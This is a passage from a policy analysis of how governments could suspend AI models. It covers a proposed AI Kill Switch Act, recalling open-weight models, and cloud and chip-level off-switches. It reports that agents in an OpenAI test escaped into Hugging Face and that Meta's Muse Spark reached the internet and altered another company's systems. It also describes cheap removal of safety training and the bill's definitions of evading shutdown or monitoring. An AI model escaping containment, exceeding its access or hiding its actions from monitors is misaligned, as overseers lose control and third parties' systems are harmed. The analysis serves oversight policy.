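The June order applied only to the provider's side. The error message in Willison's log listed Opus 4.8 as the recommended replacement, and a program could have switched to it automatically and continued its task within seconds. Stamos is right that hospitals and banks need a tested fallback if regulators are going to suspend models. But the same kind of fallback would keep a harmful agent working, unless the order also covered the agent's program or the account behind it.

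Suspending every model an agent could use would not undo its earlier actions. The agent may already have placed orders, changed records or scheduled tasks on other companies' systems. Somebody has to find and cancel the pending actions, and the effects of completed ones may need repair. A grounding leaves less to clean up, because each aircraft lands and stays on the ground.

The Hugging Face attack revealed a possible seventh site where agents could be halted. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read, so closing the store could have disrupted the group. No law that Perez surveyed provides for halting an agent at several sites at once, and none covers the servers, processors or power supply. Perez proposes that every company involved in running an agent agree on a shutdown plan before its release, and that emergency orders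 expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which would create a suspension power specifically for AI. It would initially apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

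These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", a term with four meanings:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
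- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which includes pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify the company's compliance.

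The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, the same period the FAA allowed after grounding the 737 MAX. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

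The trigger is strict in that the department, unlike the FAA, could act only after an incident had happened. The bill would therefore probably not have authorised the June suspension, because officials feared misuse of Fable but did not allege that any of the four incidents had happened. The trigger is also loose, because loss of control requires no actual harm. An agent could arguably meet the definition by pursuing a trivial goal that nobody intended.

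The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, objects that this exempts the kind of incident that alarmed lawmakers, such as OpenAI's test in which agents escaped into Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. Congress would be safer writing that limit into the bill than leaving it to be argued in an emergency.

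CyberScoop mainly objects that a mandatory switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers could exploit, like the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access. The comparison is not very convincing for cloud-served models, because Anthropic already had a switch in June and the bill would leave the company in control of it. A false shutdown order is still a real danger, so the company would need a reliable way to confirm who sent it. The article's warning that foreign customers will distrust American AI is more convincing, although the June suspension had already given them a reason to.

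A more basic omission is that the bill sets no conditions for returning a suspended system to service. A company could comply with every instruction and still have to negotiate the system's return, as Anthropic did. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. According to Perez, by early October it had gone to a House subcommittee and Moran was still its only cosponsor.

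## Suspending a model whose weights are public

The government could end access to Fable 5 in one evening because only Anthropic and its hosting partners held the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to cut off access. Each download is a complete working copy that runs without contacting the developer, and no register lists who has one. Tesla could repair its cars remotely, but a developer that later publishes a safer version of its model cannot install it on other people's machines.

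The EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. This definition suits a medical device much better than a model whose weights are public. Sending the weights back to the developer doesn't remove them from the sender's computer, and the developer can't disable a program on a computer it has no connection to. Because the measure only has to aim at these results, a developer might comply by deleting its own copy and asking everyone else to do the same.

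In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because they had skipped a required toxicity test. Users had already downloaded the files, and they reposted them on Hugging Face. The researchers had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable by its own terms, so they couldn't withdraw permission either. Nobody thought WizardLM-2 was especially dangerous, so the case is weak evidence of what a determined government could achieve, but it suggests that taking a model down after a day is too late to stop copies from circulating.

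### Copies under other names

Suspending a model whose weights are public would require finding its derivatives as well as the original file. Users compress models, merge them or train them further, then publish these derivatives under new names. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has over 100,000 derivatives there, according to *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned*. These figures exclude private copies and the products that contain the models.

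The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, compares Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Workers could find a radio on a tower, but the committees found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. They add that replacing a model's derivatives can take months.

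A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. But changing one weight among a trillion produces a different fingerprint while leaving the model's behaviour practically the same. To catch modified copies, the site would have to compare the weights or test what each model can do.

Derivatives may also be more dangerous than the original, because anyone who holds the weights can train away the safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. That experiment used OpenAI's own service for customising closed models, so closed models can have the same weakness, but a provider can withdraw such a service. The House Homeland Security Committee says that stripping the safeguards from a recent, highly capable Chinese model costs a few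 thousand dollars.

### What an order could still do

A government would still have several ways to make a public model harder to get and use:

| Step | Whom it affects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the file from hosting sites | People who have not yet downloaded it | Existing holders, foreign sites and file-sharing networks |
| End the licence | Companies that respect licences | Criminals, and anyone with an irrevocable licence |
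| Bar commercial hosts from serving it | Customers who rent access to the model | People with their own hardware or a foreign host |
| Forbid its use | Businesses that face audits or lawsuits | Users whom the authorities cannot identify |

Removal orders might face a constitutional challenge in the United States because it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

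People disagree about how much these steps would achieve together. Anthropic opposes banning US businesses from using open-weight models, arguing that people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. MacCarthy (2026) replies in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that governments also outlaw guns and child abuse images, although some people break those laws. Most users get models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could cover all of these. MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities are a serious gap and proposes closing it through cooperation, especially with China.

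How much it helps to ban a model whose weights are public depends on the harm. If the model makes fraud easier, the damage grows with the number of fraudsters who use it, so a ban that deters nine in ten of them prevents most of the damage. If the model could help someone start a pandemic, one person who ignores the ban and keeps a copy may be enough to cause one. Emergency orders are most likely to concern the second kind of danger, where a ban that some people ignore helps least.

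### How long suspending a closed model helps

Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by suspending a closed one. If a comparable model will soon be free to download, the suspension only delays access to the capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay with a general index of model ability. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

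Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the index, and its weights became public 145 days after the government ordered the June suspension. By this rough estimate, a permanent suspension would have kept that general level of ability from the public for less than five months, even if no other company had released a closed model as good.

But officials were worried about hacking, where the gap is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks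 and estimates a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see.

This assumes that open-weight developers would carry on as before, and they might not. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. They cannot do this with a model that is switched off, so a suspension might widen the gap. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a company could publish an unusually strong model at any time and close most of the gap.

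A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders use it. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' head start with Mythos may have been all that software companies needed to find and fix the worst flaws in their products. Vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer to build, so the same delay would do much less against a model that helped people make biological weapons.

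Even for software, a head start in fixing flaws helps only once the fixes reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. It turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, suspending every closed model would not have prevented this.

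### The hardware a copy needs

Since nobody can recall the file, a government might try to control the machines that run it. Large models need specialised processors to run at a useful speed, but they don't need many.

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 500 GB if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. A common type of AI server has eight processors with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total, so the model fits on one server with 140 GB left for the working memory it needs while answering. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1,400 GB and need three such servers.

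The model is too large for a laptop, but a small company can run it on one server with AI processors. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 10,000 of them. A regulator can find the data centre from satellite images and electricity contracts, but would have great trouble finding one server in an office or a rented rack. An ordinary server without AI processors can also run the model if it has enough memory, though very slowly.

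The hardware needed for a given capability also shrinks. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. A card with 32 GB of memory can hold about 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, not counting the working memory needed to run the model. If the trend holds, controls on large servers could delay the spread of a capability by some additional months, after which the regulator would have to monitor gaming computers.

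### Controls on compute

Cloud companies are the easiest place to start, because a host can cut off a customer's server in minutes and usually knows who is paying. According to research that Gomes cites, public cloud regions with AI processors exist in only 30 countries, so an agreement among a fairly small number of governments would cover them. Perez proposes giving authorities an emergency power to order a halt at the cloud level.

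But the host may not know which model a customer is running. A customer who rents a bare server loads their own files, and some processors encrypt data even while using it, so the host can't read it. To enforce an order against one model, governments would have to make hosts inspect their customers' work or make customers declare which model they run. Inspection would expose trade secrets and medical records, and a dishonest customer could name a different model.

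Recent US rules do require data centres to check their customers, but the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad, which takes thousands of processors. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies only if the amount of compute is "significant", so someone renting one server to run a finished model would probably escape notice.

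The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Export controls like these are already in force, but they give the government no way to stop a chip that somebody already has. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that exporting chips is hard to reverse for much the same reason that publishing weights is.

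Smuggling weakens the controls further. Gomes recounts that US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. If each cost $30,000, that is about 5,300 processors, enough for more than 660 eight-processor servers. Together they would be a modest cluster for training a leading model, but each server could run its own copy of a trillion-parameter model.

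Location checks could make smuggling easier to detect. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported advanced chips. Nvidia has built optional location software for its recent processors, so the technique is fairly close to practical use. But a regulator would learn only where the chip was, so it could not tell whether a chip in a permitted country was running the suspended model.

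A licensed processor would come closest to an off switch. The chip would work only while it held a current digital permit, and the regulator could stop it by refusing to renew the permit. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of separate permit-checking circuits into each chip, so that an attacker could not bypass the check by disabling one of them. Random numbers generated on the chip would prevent anyone from reusing an old permit.

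The length of the permit determines how fast such a switch could work. If permits last 30 days and expire on different dates, a chip keeps running for 15 days on average after the regulator stops renewing them, and some run for the full 30. Daily permits would come closer to a grounding, but an outage at the licensing office could shut down hospitals and banks by the next day.

This remains a design for future chips. Processors already in use have no such circuits and may run for years, and a manufacturer outside the scheme could sell chips without them. A permit also applies to the whole chip, so refusing it would stop every model on the machine, including sound ones. CyberScoop's objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, that attackers could take over a mandatory switch, is much stronger here than for cloud-served models. An attacker could steal the key that signs the permits and keep banned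 machines running, or disrupt the licensing system and stop lawful ones.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

If a government can't undo an open release, it has a strong reason to examine the model beforehand. US policy seems to do the reverse. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the government's voluntary safety review exempts open-weight models made by US companies.

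MacCarthy uses Meta's Muse Spark to illustrate the problem. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from tests for that reason.

Open models would need different tests. A reviewer can clear a closed model partly because of its safeguards, but has to expect users to remove them from an open one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want the government to develop evaluations that assume the safeguards will fail. They acknowledge that the bar for an open release might then be prohibitively high. A model that passes as a cloud service could still fail if its developer wanted to release it for download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for degrees of openness that depend on demonstrated safety,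 which would at least give developers an option between full release and none.

The technology industry mostly takes the other side. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, compares open-weight models with the open-source software that most of the internet runs on. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories within days, including OpenAI and Google, and quotes the letter's warning that "premature restrictions" could drive innovation overseas. A Just Security article similarly argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push other countries towards Chinese models without slowing China down.

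Gomes argues that restrictions move activity to places where authorities see less of it. People who lose access to a model on a monitored cloud service may turn to smuggled chips, foreign hosts or their own machines. He would allow open release but build safeguards into the hardware, and offer monitored cloud services as an alternative to hidden use.

The evidence for this displacement is weaker than he suggests. The smuggling case shows that buyers evaded restrictions on chips. In a survey he cites, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools, but the survey concerned public AI services more than downloaded weights. Neither measures what happens after a government restricts an open-weight model. His hardware safeguards would also take years to reach most machines. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it matters particularly for emergency orders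 because a regulator that drives users off commercial hosts loses the records that might have revealed an attack.

The two sides also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The industry letter says it does, while Anthropic thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly but developing a defence takes years. Anthropic has a commercial interest in closed models, and many of the letter's signatories have one in open models. Attackers are already using open-weight models. Over a few days in September and October 2026, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. One attack can't show whether attackers or defenders gain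 more overall, because nobody records the break-ins that banks prevent by testing their own systems with similar tools.

Testing before release would be much less effective if only one country did it. A US rule could stop Meta from publishing dangerous weights, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten China too. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of selling in the American market. That might persuade a developer that wants American customers, but if a developer that gives its model away left the market, Americans could still download its weights.
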